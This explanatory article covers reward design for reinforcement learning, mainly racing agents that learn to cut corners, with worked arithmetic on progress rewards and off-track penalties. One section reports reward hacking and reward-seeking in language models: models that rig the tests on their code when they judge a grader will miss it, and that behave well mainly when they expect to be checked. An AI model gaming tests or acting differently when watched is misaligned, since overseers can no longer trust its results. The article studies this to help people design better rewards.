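# Designing rewards for reinforcement learning so that agents do not learn shortcuts

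## How a reward function teaches an agent to leave the track

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to maximize a numerical score by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number, and changes so that behavior followed by high numbers becomes more frequent, without anyone showing it the right move. Engineers have used this method to beat the best human players of Go, to control the plasma in fusion reactors, and more recently to improve language models at mathematics and programming. A person writes the rule that produces the number, and the program learns whatever behavior that rule rewards, which may differ from what the person intended. The usual problem is a shortcut, which is behavior that gains reward or speed in a way the designer would reject, such as a racing car crossing the grass on the inside of a bend.

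### Agents, rewards and returns

The agent is the program that learns, and its environment is everything it acts on. At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the reward function, a rule the designer wrote, gives the agent a number called the reward. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes Gran Turismo Sophy, a racing agent that Sony AI trained to beat leading human players of a PlayStation driving game. Ten times a second, the agent received information including the car's velocity, the load on each tyre and the shape of the course over roughly the next six seconds. It then output two numbers, one for throttle or brake and one for steering.

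An agent's policy is its way of choosing actions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates deterministic policies, which give one action for each state, from stochastic policies, which give every action a probability. Some randomness is useful in training, since an agent that always does the same thing may never find anything better. In most current work, the policy is a neural network that takes the state as input.

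One run from start to finish is an episode, and the record of its states and actions is a trajectory. Training aims at the return, the sum of the rewards over the episode. For an episode of n steps with rewards r₁ to rₙ, the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each further step into the future. At γ = 1 all rewards count equally. At γ = 0.95 a reward ten steps away counts for about 60 per cent of an immediate one, and at γ = 0 only the next reward counts at all.

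Learning starts from a policy that is close to random. The agent drives an episode, and the learning algorithm compares the results with predictions based on earlier episodes. Actions that turned out better than predicted become more probable, others become less probable, and the agent drives again. Gran Turismo Sophy needed a few hours to learn to get round a track and a day or two to become faster than 95 per cent of the human drivers in a reference set. It then trained for nine more days or longer, accumulating over 45,000 hours of driving, before its lap times stopped improving. Nothing in this loop refers to the true objective, meaning what the designer wants achieved whether or not it is in the reward, so the agent cannot detect a difference between the true objective and the reward.

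### A track where the cut pays

An agent drives a car on an imaginary track that bends around a grass infield. Each episode is one attempted lap, ending when the car crosses the finish line or after 100 seconds, whichever comes first. The agent loses 1 point for every second that passes, with no discounting (γ = 1). The true objective is the fastest lap within the track limits.

| Conduct | Lap time | Time off the track | Return |
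|---|---|---|---|
| Legal lap, skilled driver | 50 s | 0 s | −50 |
| Legal lap, novice | 90 s | 0 s | −90 |
| Lap with a cut across the infield, any driver | 46 s | 1.5 s | −46 |
| No finish | 100 s | varies | −100 |

The best legal lap returns −50 and the cut returns −46, so an agent that learns well will learn to cut. The designer wanted the agent to be quick while staying on the tarmac, but the reward function only rewards being quick. Discounting does not fix this. With γ = 0.99 applied once a second, the returns become about −39.5 and −37.0. The gap narrows, but the cut still scores higher, because fewer penalties add up to a smaller total at any discount factor above zero.

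Developers of real racing agents have faced the same incentive. Wurman and colleagues rewarded their Gran Turismo agent mainly for centreline progress, the distance gained along the middle line of the track since the last step. A car that cuts a corner can rejoin the track much further along that line, so they withheld the progress reward while the car was off course and added a penalty that on most tracks grew with the square of the speed. In a test on one track, averaged over five training runs, removing the penalty reduced the share of laps within the limits from 98 to 90 per cent. It also made the average lap 0.6 seconds slower, so most of the excursions were probably sloppy driving rather than profitable cuts. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) describes a later agent for the same series of games, which has an explicit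 "shortcut penalty" for cutting corners. Both projects count a car as off course when at least three tyres are outside the limits.

### Two failures that look the same from the trackside

A car may cross the grass on every lap because the reward makes crossing the best policy. This is the case on the imaginary track, and researchers call such a reward misspecified. More training only makes the car take the shortcut more reliably. In the DeepMind article *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) attribute such behaviour to the specification of the task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. One of their examples is a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm turned the red block upside down instead. They add that a strong algorithm may find an intricate loophole, while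 a weaker one would miss it and behave more as intended. A reward that has worked well for one agent may therefore fail with a more capable one.

The car may also cut across the grass even when the legal lap is the best policy. Suppose the designer subtracts 10 points for the cut, which now returns −56, while a skilled legal lap returns −50. An agent that still needs 90 seconds for the legal route does better by cutting, and it may never practise that route enough to discover the higher return. The reward ranks the two laps correctly, so this is an exploration failure.

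Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, produced both failures by changing a single number. The agent starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid and earns 10 points for reaching the opposite corner, which takes at least eight moves. A pit four moves from the start ends the episode and normally subtracts 10 points, but Jueng made it add points instead. Every other move subtracts 0.1 points, and the discount factor γ is 0.95.

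With the pit at +5, the agent ended in the pit in all ten training runs. Yet the route to the goal was better under the very reward Jueng had written:

- goal: seven moves at −0.1, then 10 points, which after discounting is worth 6.38 at the start;
- pit: three moves at −0.1, then 5 points, worth about 4.0.

With the pit at +20, the pit route was worth 16.86, and all ten runs again ended there, this time because the pit was the best destination. The two routes are equally good at a pit reward of 7.774. Without discounting, they would be equal at 9.6, so for any pit reward between these two values, the pit is optimal only because of discounting. A designer who chooses γ to make training smoother therefore also has a small influence on which behavior is optimal.

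The learning rule explains the runs at +5. Jueng used Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimated return for each action in each cell. After a move, it shifts the estimate part of the way towards the sum of the reward just received and γ times the best estimate in the next cell. The goal's reward therefore affects the estimates only once the agent has reached the goal, and then spreads backwards about one cell per visit. The pit is closer and ends the episode, so the agent rarely reaches the goal. Jueng first took the +5 result for reward hacking, and corrected this only after computing the best policy and comparing it with the learned one.

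That computation is easy for 25 cells but infeasible for a racing game. A designer can still run a weaker test by using the same reward function to score a skilled driver's recorded legal lap. If the recorded lap scores higher than the agent's, the shortcut cannot be the best policy, and the problem is in the learning. If the agent's shortcut scores higher, better exploration will not help unless another legal lap scores higher still.

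Misspecified rewards and exploration failures need different remedies. A misspecified reward needs a change to the task. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases of surprising behaviour by AI systems, distinguishes flaws in the reward signal, which call for a new reward, from environments with too few constraints, which call for bug fixes or explicit limits. On the imaginary track, the designer could penalise driving on the grass or wall the grass off. An exploration failure needs a change in what the agent experiences during training, and a penalty that already ranks the laps correctly may not fix it.

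The division is less clear in practice. *SAGE* (2025) trained a language model to rewrite search queries so that a search engine would return better results. Modern search engines already do well with the user's own wording, so copying the query unchanged earned a high reward immediately, and the model kept doing it. *SAGE* calls this both a "deceptive local optimum" and reward hacking, though Jueng would not call it reward hacking if better rewrites would have scored higher. *SAGE* then changed the reward to encourage exploration, by penalizing output identical to the input.

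Others have found the problem harder to fix. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), a model trained in small gridworlds settled on an unsafe policy after finding a high-reward shortcut, even when its prompt encouraged exploration. Changing how training credited individual steps, or how much history the model received, did not readily fix this. A small bonus for randomness had no effect, and a large one made the output incoherent. The proposed explanation is that such a bonus varies the choice of single words, whereas finding another solution requires sticking with a different course of action. Similarly, a racing driver is unlikely to find a new line through a whole lap by making small random steering movements.

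### Hacking, side effects and reward-seeking

Reward hacking means scoring high on the written reward while failing the true objective, as a car does when it cuts across the infield. A side effect is harm that an agent causes on the way to its goal and that the reward does not count. *Social Impact*, a section of a textbook on artificial intelligence, illustrates both with a delivery robot. If the robot is told to be as quick as possible, it may spill coffee on the carpet, and spilling it may be optimal under the specified rewards. If it throws all the mail in the garbage to leave none undelivered, it has hacked its reward. On the track, a car that flattens a row of marker cones during a legal 50-second lap has done what the designer wanted but has also caused damage. The designer can fix this by adding a penalty for the damage, without changing how the reward measures a good lap.

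Reward-seeking differs from reward-hacking in that it concerns how an agent decides what to do. Alex Meinke, a researcher at the safety organisation Apollo Research, drew the distinction in a December 2026 note, *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026). Under Meinke's definitions, a model is reward-hacking when it takes actions its designers did not intend and gets high reward for them. It is reward-seeking when it actively reasons about what would earn high reward and acts on the answer. Either can occur without the other. The agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which circled to hit the same targets instead of finishing the race, hacked its reward with no concept of reward. A language model that considers rigging the tests on its code, reasons that a grader would probably catch it, and writes a legitimate solution instead is seeking reward without hacking it. A model that concludes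 the grader would probably miss the rigging, and so rigs the tests, does both. A model that just solves the task does neither.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader favoured a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user or the developer, favoured its opposite; the other set reversed these preferences. The gap between the two copies' coding styles shows how far the model follows the grader. It trended upwards over a reinforcement learning run on OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The gap also rose from 33 to 86 points in one model that other researchers had trained to hack rewards, though far less in a second such model. Reward hacking and reward-seeking evidently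 often go together, but neither implies the other.

The distinction matters little for a racing agent, which has no concept of a grader and so cannot behave differently when it expects to be graded. It matters a good deal for language models, because a model that is good at seeking reward behaves well wherever it expects to be checked. Its good behavior in tests is therefore weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

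### What the designer has to deliver

A designer should first state the full reward function, including its discount factor, its time limit and its definition of "off the track", since each of these can determine which lap scores highest. The designer should also show that the reward ranks behavior correctly. On the imaginary track, this means subtracting one lap's score from the other's, and the time-only reward fails because it scores the shortcut 4 points above the intended lap. On a real track, the designer has to list the kinds of lap a car might drive, score each, and show that the intended lap scores highest.

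The designer also needs to test trained agents, because a correct ranking does not guarantee that training will find the best policy, and the list covers only behavior that somebody thought of. Testing agents does not replace checking the ranking, however. Jueng's grid with the pit at +5 would have passed a check of the ranking, yet every agent trained on it went into the pit. Someone who only watched the agents could not have distinguished that grid from the one with the pit at +20.

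## Choosing what earns reward: lap time, progress or closeness to a line

A designer has to decide what earns reward before setting a penalty for crossing the grass. For a racing car, the usual candidates are lap time, distance gained along the track, speed along a reference line, and closeness to a precomputed racing line. The designer wants a short lap time, and following a racing line is one idea of how to get it.

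The standard textbooks recommend rewarding the outcome. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their textbook on artificial intelligence, advise basing the performance measure on what one wants achieved rather than on how one thinks the agent should behave. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give almost the same advice in their textbook on reinforcement learning, and add that knowledge about good technique belongs in the agent's starting policy or its starting estimates of future reward.

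Published work often rewards methods rather than outcomes. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) found that 13 of the 19 papers they examined clearly did so, rewarding behaviour such as staying near the middle of the lane, steering straight or not changing lanes. These habits usually accompany good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also applies when a car moves over to avoid an erratic pedestrian. Knox and colleagues accept rewards for methods when the designer can justify them. In racing, the justification is nearly always that an agent which starts out driving at random learns too little from the outcome alone.

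### A cost per second

The most direct reward is the one already in use on the imaginary track, a fixed cost for time:

r = −Δt

where Δt is the length of a step in seconds.

With a lap-time reward, an untrained agent gets the same score whatever it does until it happens to finish a lap. On the imaginary track, a car that never moves returns −100, and so does a car that drives 900 m well and then runs out of time. The agent therefore can't tell which actions are better. Even after it finishes a lap, a change in lap time is hard to trace to particular actions, as Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2021) point out in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

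While developing Gran Turismo Sophy, Wurman and colleagues tried a fixed penalty per step. On the Lago Maggiore track, the average lap time over five training runs was above 130 seconds, compared with 114.47 seconds with their usual progress reward. The gap is large, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because they do not explain how they set up the penalty. Their supplementary code treats driving as a continuing task, so crossing the finish line does not end the episode. If the step-penalty runs used that code, every policy received the same penalty regardless of speed, and the agent had no incentive to drive faster.

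Ending the episode at the finish line would not have helped much either. Their discount factor was 0.9896, applied ten times a second. At the start of a lap, this shrinks the benefit of finishing a second sooner to less than a hundred-thousandth of its full value. So the test shows that a time penalty alone fails in a system tuned for a progress reward, but not whether it could work in a system designed for that penalty.

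A time penalty does work when the end is only a few steps away. *Benchmarking Learning-Based Formula 1 Race Strategies* (2025) makes each step a whole lap, sets the reward to a constant minus the lap time, and uses γ = 1, so that the highest return means the shortest race. The constant keeps the numbers in a convenient range and doesn't change which strategy is best, because every race has the same number of laps. On the imaginary track, where each step is a slice of time, a constant could make slower laps score higher. If the agent received 2 points per second along with the penalty of 1, the novice's lap would return +90 and the skilled driver's +50.

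*Race to Recovery* (Ilie, Cabral and Givigi, 2026) uses a time penalty to teach a car to get out of a skid. The car loses 0.01 points per step, at 100 steps a second, gains 100 points for regaining control and loses 50 for leaving its lane. The trained policy needed about a third of a second to recover from the easier skids, so the reward for success came soon. The policy also had a head start because it had already learned to race, with a reward for progress.

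### Why progress stands in for lap time

Centreline progress gives the agent something to learn from at every step:

r = s′ − s

Here s is the car's position along the track's centreline, in metres from the start, and s′ is its position one step later. To get s, the program finds the point on the centreline closest to the car. An agent that has never finished a lap can still learn that accelerating earns more reward than braking.

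However, the sum of these rewards over a lap is just the length of the lap. Let the centreline of the imaginary track be 1,000 m long. In an undiscounted one-lap episode every finished lap then earns 1,000, at any speed, and the agent has no reason to hurry. Speed starts to matter if the designer discounts, or if the episode runs for a fixed time instead of a fixed distance:

| Conduct | One lap, γ = 1 | One lap, γ = 0.99 per second | Fixed 100 s, γ = 1 |
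|---|---|---|---|
| Legal lap, skilled driver (50 s) | 1,000 | 790 | 2,000 |
| Legal lap, novice (90 s) | 1,000 | 661 | 1,111 |
| Lap with a cut (46 s) | 1,000 | 805 | 2,174 |

The figures assume that each driver makes progress at an even rate. Total progress over a fixed time is the average speed along the centreline multiplied by that time, and lap time is the track length divided by the same average speed, so anything that raises progress lowers lap time. Progress can therefore replace lap time as the reward, but it has the same fault as the time-only reward because the driver who cuts the corners still earns the most.

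Bári and colleagues (2025), in *Vision based driving agent for race car simulation environments*, reach the progress reward from the way human drivers practise. They watch a display of how far ahead of or behind a reference lap they are, and check whether a new line through a corner made the gap better or worse. If the reference lap runs along the centreline at a constant speed v, the time gained in one step is

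(s′ − s)/v − Δt

Every step has the same length, so Bári and colleagues drop the last term and keep the progress. A designer with one-lap episodes might do better to keep the last term too. With v = 20 m/s, the skilled legal lap on the imaginary track then returns 0, the novice's −40 and the cut +4. The gaps between these returns are the same as under the pure time penalty, but the agent now gets useful feedback long before it first finishes a lap. The progress term works much like potential-based shaping, which adds reward without changing the best policies.

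Fuchs and colleagues successfully trained an agent to race in *Gran Turismo Sport* by rewarding progress, using 80 cars at a time in runs of 100 seconds. Their discount factor, γ, was about 0.98 and applied ten times a second, so progress five seconds ahead counted for a little over a third of immediate progress. They describe γ as a trade-off, because a higher value brings the reward closer to lap time but makes it harder to tell which actions earned it.

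When rewarded only for progress, the cars did not brake for sharp curves and scraped along the walls instead. Fuchs and colleagues attribute this to the low discount factor, which gives speed now more weight than speed after the corner. They therefore subtracted a penalty for touching a wall, proportional to the square of the car's speed. A fixed penalty had failed because the agent ignored it when it was small, and braked to a halt and stayed there when it was large.

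Imamura, Seno and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reused this reward but justified the penalty differently. They say that hitting a wall can save time, and that the penalty keeps the agent from learning to do so. If discounting causes the wall-riding, a higher γ should stop it. If leaning on the wall is actually faster, it is a shortcut like the infield, and the agent will use it at any γ unless the reward penalizes it. Neither team ran the test that would show which explanation is right.

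With the penalty in place, the agent beat the fastest human in all three settings tested. In one, it lapped in 75.913 seconds, against 76.062 for the best of 52,303 players and 82.3 for the median player. It also learned to enter a bend wide, cut close to the inside and run wide again at the exit, as good drivers do, though nobody had shown it a racing line.

Progress is a useful proxy for lap time, but not for winning a race. Wurman and colleagues found that an agent rewarded only for progress would follow a fast opponent and keep earning reward for the distance it covered, because overtaking risked a crash. They had to add a separate reward for gaining ground on other cars.

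### Distance the car never drove

Measuring progress along the centreline has a flaw that matters for shortcuts, which is that it gives a car extra credit for driving on the inside of a bend, where the path is shorter. If the centreline bends with radius R and the car drives d metres inside it, each metre driven counts as R/(R − d) metres of progress. With R = 50 and d = 5, ten metres of driving count as 11.1. On the tarmac this is harmless and even useful because, as Imamura and colleagues note, it rewards the shorter path through a corner.

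The same formula gives too much reward on the infield. A car driving 25 m inside the centreline earns double for every metre. Where two stretches of track run side by side with grass between them, the closest point on the centreline jumps from one stretch to the other as the car passes halfway across the grass, and a single step can earn the reward for all the track between those two points.

Suppose every driver on the imaginary track covers the 890 m outside the bend in 44.5 seconds, at 20 m/s. The cutter gains the other 110 m of progress in 1.5 seconds on the grass, although at the same speed the car travels only 30 m in that time.

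One remedy is to give no progress reward while the car is off the surface, as Wurman and colleagues did. The cutter then earns 890 per lap of 46 seconds, or about 1,935 over 100 seconds, which is less than the skilled driver's 2,000. In this example, withholding the reward is enough to make the best legal lap the best policy. The novice, however, earns only 1,111 by staying legal and so still gains by cutting until the bend becomes easier. The program also has to discard the skipped distance permanently. If it compares the car's position on rejoining with its last position on the tarmac, it credits the full 110 m one step late.

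Capping the reward per step is a weaker fix. If the car's top speed is 30 m/s, legal driving can't yield much more than 3 m in a tenth of a second, so the designer can cut off anything above that. The cap removes the jump, but the cutter still collects up to 45 m on the grass and about 2,033 over 100 seconds, slightly more than the legal driver. A cap is useful against glitches in the position data, but it should not be the only defence against cutting.

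*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) rewards a racing drone for getting closer to the centre of the next gate, and the target moves on only when the drone has passed that gate. A drone that skips a gate therefore earns no reward for progress further along the course. In car racing, a designer could get a similar effect by placing checkpoints across the track, including one on the stretch that the cut avoids.

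Any other reward based on centreline distance needs the same care. Wurman and colleagues measured gains on opponents along the centreline too, so cutting a corner could earn the overtaking bonus. At the Circuit de la Sarthe, the Le Mans track, they switched that bonus off in the first and last chicanes.

Getting the sign of progress wrong can also reward the wrong behaviour. *Self-Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Superbike Racing in Simulation* (2026) multiplies progress by −1 when the motorbike points more than 90 degrees away from the direction of the track. This works if progress is a distance that is never negative. If progress is already negative when the bike goes backwards, the two minus signs cancel and the agent earns reward for riding the wrong way.

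### Speed along a line, minus deviation

Some designers reward the car's speed along the road, v cos α, where v is the car's speed and α is the angle between its heading and the road. Summed over time, this reward is roughly the distance covered, so it behaves much like a progress reward, except that it gives no extra credit for taking the inside of a bend.

Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues (2018), in *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that this was not enough to teach a car to drive in the rally game *World Rally Championship 6*. The car slid along the guard rail, which made sense, since the rail runs parallel to the road. They subtracted the distance d from the middle of the road:

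r = v(cos α − d)

On one track, this reduced collisions from 9.2 to 2.3 per kilometre and average speed from 106.3 to 91.4 km/h. The trained car stayed near the middle and did not take turns on the inside, as a racing driver would. Jaritz and colleagues put this down partly to the network's lack of anticipation, but the reward is enough to explain it, because a car on the inside of the road loses points at every step, and loses more the faster it goes.

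They also tried a version that penalized only distance beyond the edge of the road, replacing d with max(d − w/2, 0), where w is the road's width. This is closer to the textbook advice, since it leaves the choice of line to the agent. It still produced far fewer collisions than the reward without d, though it did worst of the three versions that penalized distance. They guess that because the penalty is zero everywhere on the road, it gives the learning algorithm no direction in which to improve there.

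In *Reward Signal Design for Autonomous Racing*, Evans, Engelbrecht and Jordaan (2021) compared several kinds of reward on a simulated one-tenth-scale car. A conventional controller followed a precomputed line, and the network adjusted its steering to avoid obstacles. Every agent got +1 for finishing a lap and −1 for crashing, plus one of the rewards in the table. The reference line was either the centreline or the line of minimum curvature, which bends as little as the track allows and is usually close to the fastest.

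| Reward per step | Reference line | Lap, empty track | Lap, obstacles | Laps completed, obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.7 s | 11.1 s | 99.8% |
| Progress: 0.5 × share of lap gained | Centreline | 8.5 s | 10.0 s | 95.8% |
| Progress: 0.5 × share of lap gained | Minimum curvature | 9.6 s | 9.9 s | 98.3% |
| Speed minus deviation: 0.04 v cos α − 0.004 d | Centreline | 9.5 s | 9.4 s | 99.9% |
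| Speed minus deviation: 0.04 v cos α − 0.004 d | Minimum curvature | 8.5 s | 8.8 s | 94.3% |
| Steering penalty: −0.01 × steering angle | – | 9.8 s | 10.2 s | 97.0% |

Rewarding speed minus deviation from the minimum-curvature line gave the fastest laps with obstacles, but also the most crashes. Evans and colleagues suggest that the progress reward did worse because it reflects only the car's position and not its velocity. Another possible reason is that the progress reward totals 0.5 on every finished lap, so only discounting could make a fast lap worth more than a slow one. Evans and colleagues don't report the spread across repeated training runs, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 seconds mean little.

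The steering penalty is the clearest case of rewarding a method. It was meant to help the car find a fast line, since fast lines curve gently, but the car kept to the middle of the track and took a long way round the corners. The penalty discouraged steering at every moment, whereas a line that needs little steering over a whole bend may require the car to turn towards the outside first.

### Closeness to a racing line

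A designer who has already computed a good line can reward the agent for staying near it. Following a legal line keeps the car off the infield, and the reward gives the agent detailed guidance from its first lap. But rewarding closeness alone is dangerous because it can favor slower driving. If the car on the imaginary track gets 1 point for every second it spends on the line, a skilled lap earns 50 points, a novice's lap earns 90, and parking on the line until time runs out earns 100.

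The reward therefore has to include speed. *Track-Guided Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Drifting with Minimum-Lap-Time Planning* (2026) scales its reward with velocity and uses a bell-shaped curve for closeness, so small deviations lower the reward only a little and large ones lower it a lot. This gives the agent some room to look for something better than the plan.

How much freedom an agent needs to leave a planned line depends on how good the line is. The built-in driver of *Gran Turismo Sport* follows a fixed line with a safety margin, and in one of the tests by Fuchs and colleagues it was slower than 82.6 per cent of the human players. They add that a small slip changes which line is fastest from there on, so a precomputed line is out of date as soon as the car strays from it. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* compares reinforcement learning with conventional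 controllers that track a planned path, and attributes the advantage of reinforcement learning to a better objective rather than better optimization of the same one.

A precomputed line is probably most useful when the agent has little training experience. Evans and colleagues trained each agent for only 100,000 steps, whereas Ilie and colleagues trained their racing policy for 120 million and prescribed no line. They rewarded progress along the centreline and penalised leaving the track, and the policy learned by itself to drift round slippery corners, which was the quickest way through them. They cut each run off after about 41 seconds, but the learning algorithm added an estimate of the reward the car would have earned afterwards, so that the cut-off did not become part of the task.

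Progress is now the usual choice in racing. The default reward for *Gran Turismo 7* described in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives progress a weight of 1.0 in both time trials and races against opponents. *Self driving algorithm for an active four wheel drive racecar* (2025) combines progress with a large bonus for completing a lap and penalties for ending early.

Rewards for ordinary road driving include more terms for how the car should drive. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) rewards progress along the lane and, with a smaller weight, speed. It subtracts the car's distance from the middle of the lane, measured as a fraction of the lane's width, and takes off 40 points for a crash or for leaving the road. People want a car in traffic to keep to its lane, so the lane-position term departs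 less from the textbook advice than it would on a race track. However, it still penalizes a car for moving over to give an obstacle more room.

Knox and colleagues recommend that designers who add such guidance write down the true reward separately and report both scores. Fuchs and colleagues came close to this by training on progress but judging each version of the agent by its lap time. On the imaginary track, that check would select the agent that takes the shortcut, so it would have to count only legal laps.

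## Setting the cost of leaving the track: penalty, early ending or constraint

On the imaginary track, the lap across the infield scores best whether the reward measures lap time or plain centreline progress, so the designer has to make it score worse than the best legal lap. Designers usually do this by subtracting a penalty for each second the car spends on the grass. They can also end the episode as soon as the car leaves the track, or set a limit on time off the track and let the training algorithm adjust the penalty until the agent stays within the limit. All three methods require a shortcut that a program can measure, and each can fail in a way the designer could have predicted with simple arithmetic.

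### A price per second

Let p be the penalty for each second off the track, on top of the 1 point that every second already costs. The lap with the cut takes 46 seconds, 1.5 of them on the grass, so it returns −46 − 1.5p. A skilled legal lap returns −50. The legal lap scores higher when

46 + 1.5p > 50, which means p > 4/1.5 ≈ 2.67

With a penalty of 2 per second off the track, the cut returns −49 and is still better than staying on the track, but with a penalty of 3 it returns −50.5, which is half a point worse than staying on. In general, the penalty per second must be greater than the seconds saved divided by the seconds spent off the track. Discounting lowers this threshold somewhat, because the agent incurs the penalty during the cut but saves the four seconds at the end of the lap. With γ = 0.99 per second, the threshold is between about 1.7 and 2.6, depending on where in the lap the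 cut comes.

A real track has many places to cut, and each has its own ratio of time saved to time spent on the grass. Deterring a cut that saves only 1 second but takes just 0.2 seconds on the grass requires a penalty rate above 5. A single rate for the whole track must therefore exceed the highest ratio anywhere on it. The alternative is to set a higher penalty in some places, as Wurman and colleagues did at the Circuit de la Sarthe, where they doubled it in the first and final chicanes (tight sequences of bends that force cars to slow down).

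The penalty needed also depends on the units of the main reward. If the agent earns 1 point per metre of progress, and a skilled driver who stays on the track covers 20 metres per second, each second saved is worth 20 points. The threshold is then 2.67 × 20, or about 53 points per second off the track, assuming that an agent that cuts the corner also collects the reward for the progress it skipped. A faster car covers more metres per second, which makes each second saved worth more points, so a penalty that was high enough may become too low.

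Setting a very large penalty to avoid these calculations can make the agent too cautious, because a car driven near its limits will sometimes run wide by accident. With a penalty of 3 points per second, a slip of 0.2 seconds loses 0.6 points. With a penalty of 300, it loses 60 points, more than the whole lap is worth, and the agent does better by staying well away from the edge and losing time in every corner. Large penalties can also disrupt training. Wurman and colleagues found that theirs made the network that predicts future reward unstable, and they had to cap the size of its updates. Large penalties are a particular problem early in training, when the agent can hardly drive.

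### What counts as off the track

The 1.5 seconds in this calculation depend on what counts as leaving the track. Wurman and colleagues took their rule, at least three tyres out, from the game itself. They could not simply use the edges of the track, because the game often treats kerbs and other tarmac beyond the edges as legal. Sony AI's *Training the World’s Fastest Gran Turismo Racer* (2022), a blog post about the same agent, gives the same rule as "more than two tires" off the tarmac or kerbs.

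Other projects are stricter. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a later reward for Gran Turismo Sophy that penalises the time any one tyre is off course. In *Towards an Autonomous Test Driver*, Subosits, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained an agent at the Toyota Research Institute to stand in for a professional driver in a simulated Lexus racing car. They required all four tyres to be inside the white lines, but widened the limits wherever the human driver's recorded laps had used more space, so that the human would not have a wider track than the agent when their lap times were compared.

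"All four tyres" is easy to misread. The Toyota rule requires all four to be inside the track, so one tyre out is an offence. The most lenient rule possible would count a car as off only when all four are outside. Anyone copying a penalty from a paper needs to check which definition it uses, because the appropriate weight depends on it. If a more lenient rule counted only 1.2 seconds of the infield cut, for example, the weight would have to exceed 4/1.2, or about 3.33.

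Anything that doesn't count as leaving the track also goes unpunished. Under the three-tyre rule, a car can run with two wheels on the grass all the way round, and a well-trained agent will do this wherever it is faster. That is harmless if the designer would accept it from a human driver. Sony AI describes Gran Turismo Sophy drifting through a series of bends on the Dragon Trail Seaside track, using as much of the kerb as it could while staying in control, which was legal.

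### Why the penalty grows with speed

With a fixed penalty per second on the grass, a car loses fewer points the faster it crosses. The infield crossing on the imaginary track is 30 metres long and takes 1.5 seconds at 20 m/s. If the agent learns to cross at 30 m/s, it spends 1 second on the grass and finishes the lap in 45.5 seconds. The table compares three penalties, each set to deduct 4.5 points for the slower crossing.

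| Penalty per second off the track | Return, crossing at 20 m/s | Charge, crossing at 30 m/s | Return, crossing at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: 3 | −50.5 | 3.0 | −48.5 |
| Proportional to speed: 0.15v | −50.5 | 4.5 | −50.0 |
| Proportional to squared speed: 0.0075v² | −50.5 | 6.75 | −52.25 |

Under the fixed penalty, the fast crossing scores better than the legal lap's −50. A penalty proportional to speed is equivalent to a fixed penalty per metre of grass, and here the fast and slow crossings tie. Only the penalty on squared speed makes the fast crossing less attractive than the slow one.

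On two of their three tracks, Wurman and colleagues based the penalty on squared speed to discourage cuts that gain a lot of ground. On the Sarthe circuit, where the car can exceed 300 km/h, they used plain speed to avoid "an explosion in values", since the square of 300 is 90,000. The squared penalty deters fast cuts better but is harder to train with.

Subosits and colleagues make the penalty grow with distance from the track as well. Their formula is q·e·v², where q is a weight, v is the car's speed and e is its sideways position, equal to 1 at the left edge and −1 at the right. As printed, the formula changes sign with e and would reward the car for leaving the track on one side, so anyone reusing it should take the absolute value of e.

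Some work on ordinary road driving still uses a fixed penalty. *CRAFT* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) scores short simulated drives and subtracts 1.5 points for every tenth of a second off the road. Progress can earn up to 8 points in the same step, so this penalty alone would not always outweigh the gain from leaving the road. However, the progress reward shrinks as the car strays from its route, and a separate penalty of 1.5 points applies when it is off the route altogether.

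| Source | When the charge applies | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Wurman and colleagues, two tracks | Three or more tyres out | Time off × squared speed |
| Wurman and colleagues, Sarthe | Three or more tyres out | Time off × speed, doubled in two chicanes |
| *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* | Three or more tyres out | Time off × speed |
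| Ma and colleagues, on the later Gran Turismo Sophy | Any tyre out | Time off |
| Subosits and colleagues | Any tyre beyond the (widened) lines | Sideways position × squared speed |
| Chen and colleagues | Car off the road | Fixed per step |

### Two tracks, two results

Sony's researchers trained Gran Turismo Sophy without the off-course penalty on two tracks and got opposite results. The test by Wurman and colleagues mentioned earlier was on Lago Maggiore, where the agent drove fewer clean laps without the penalty (90 per cent against 98) and had a slower average lap (115.07 seconds against 114.47). If the agent had been leaving the track to save time, removing the penalty should have made it faster.

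Sony AI reports that an agent trained on the Sarthe circuit without a penalty for leaving the track lapped faster by ignoring the track limits, but that the game would have given it 28 seconds of penalties for doing so.

Part of the explanation comes from Wurman and colleagues, who describe the corners at Sarthe as "particularly easy to cut" and used a much faster car there. The rest is inference. On Maggiore, a car that leaves the tarmac probably loses more time from reduced grip than it saves by taking a shorter route, so the penalty mostly taught the agent to drive tidily. Wurman and colleagues describe their penalties as quick feedback for staying on the track. They mention removing only the penalty, so the agent on Maggiore probably still earned no progress reward while off course and had nothing to gain by skipping a corner. Sony AI does not say whether the same was true of the Sarthe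 agent.

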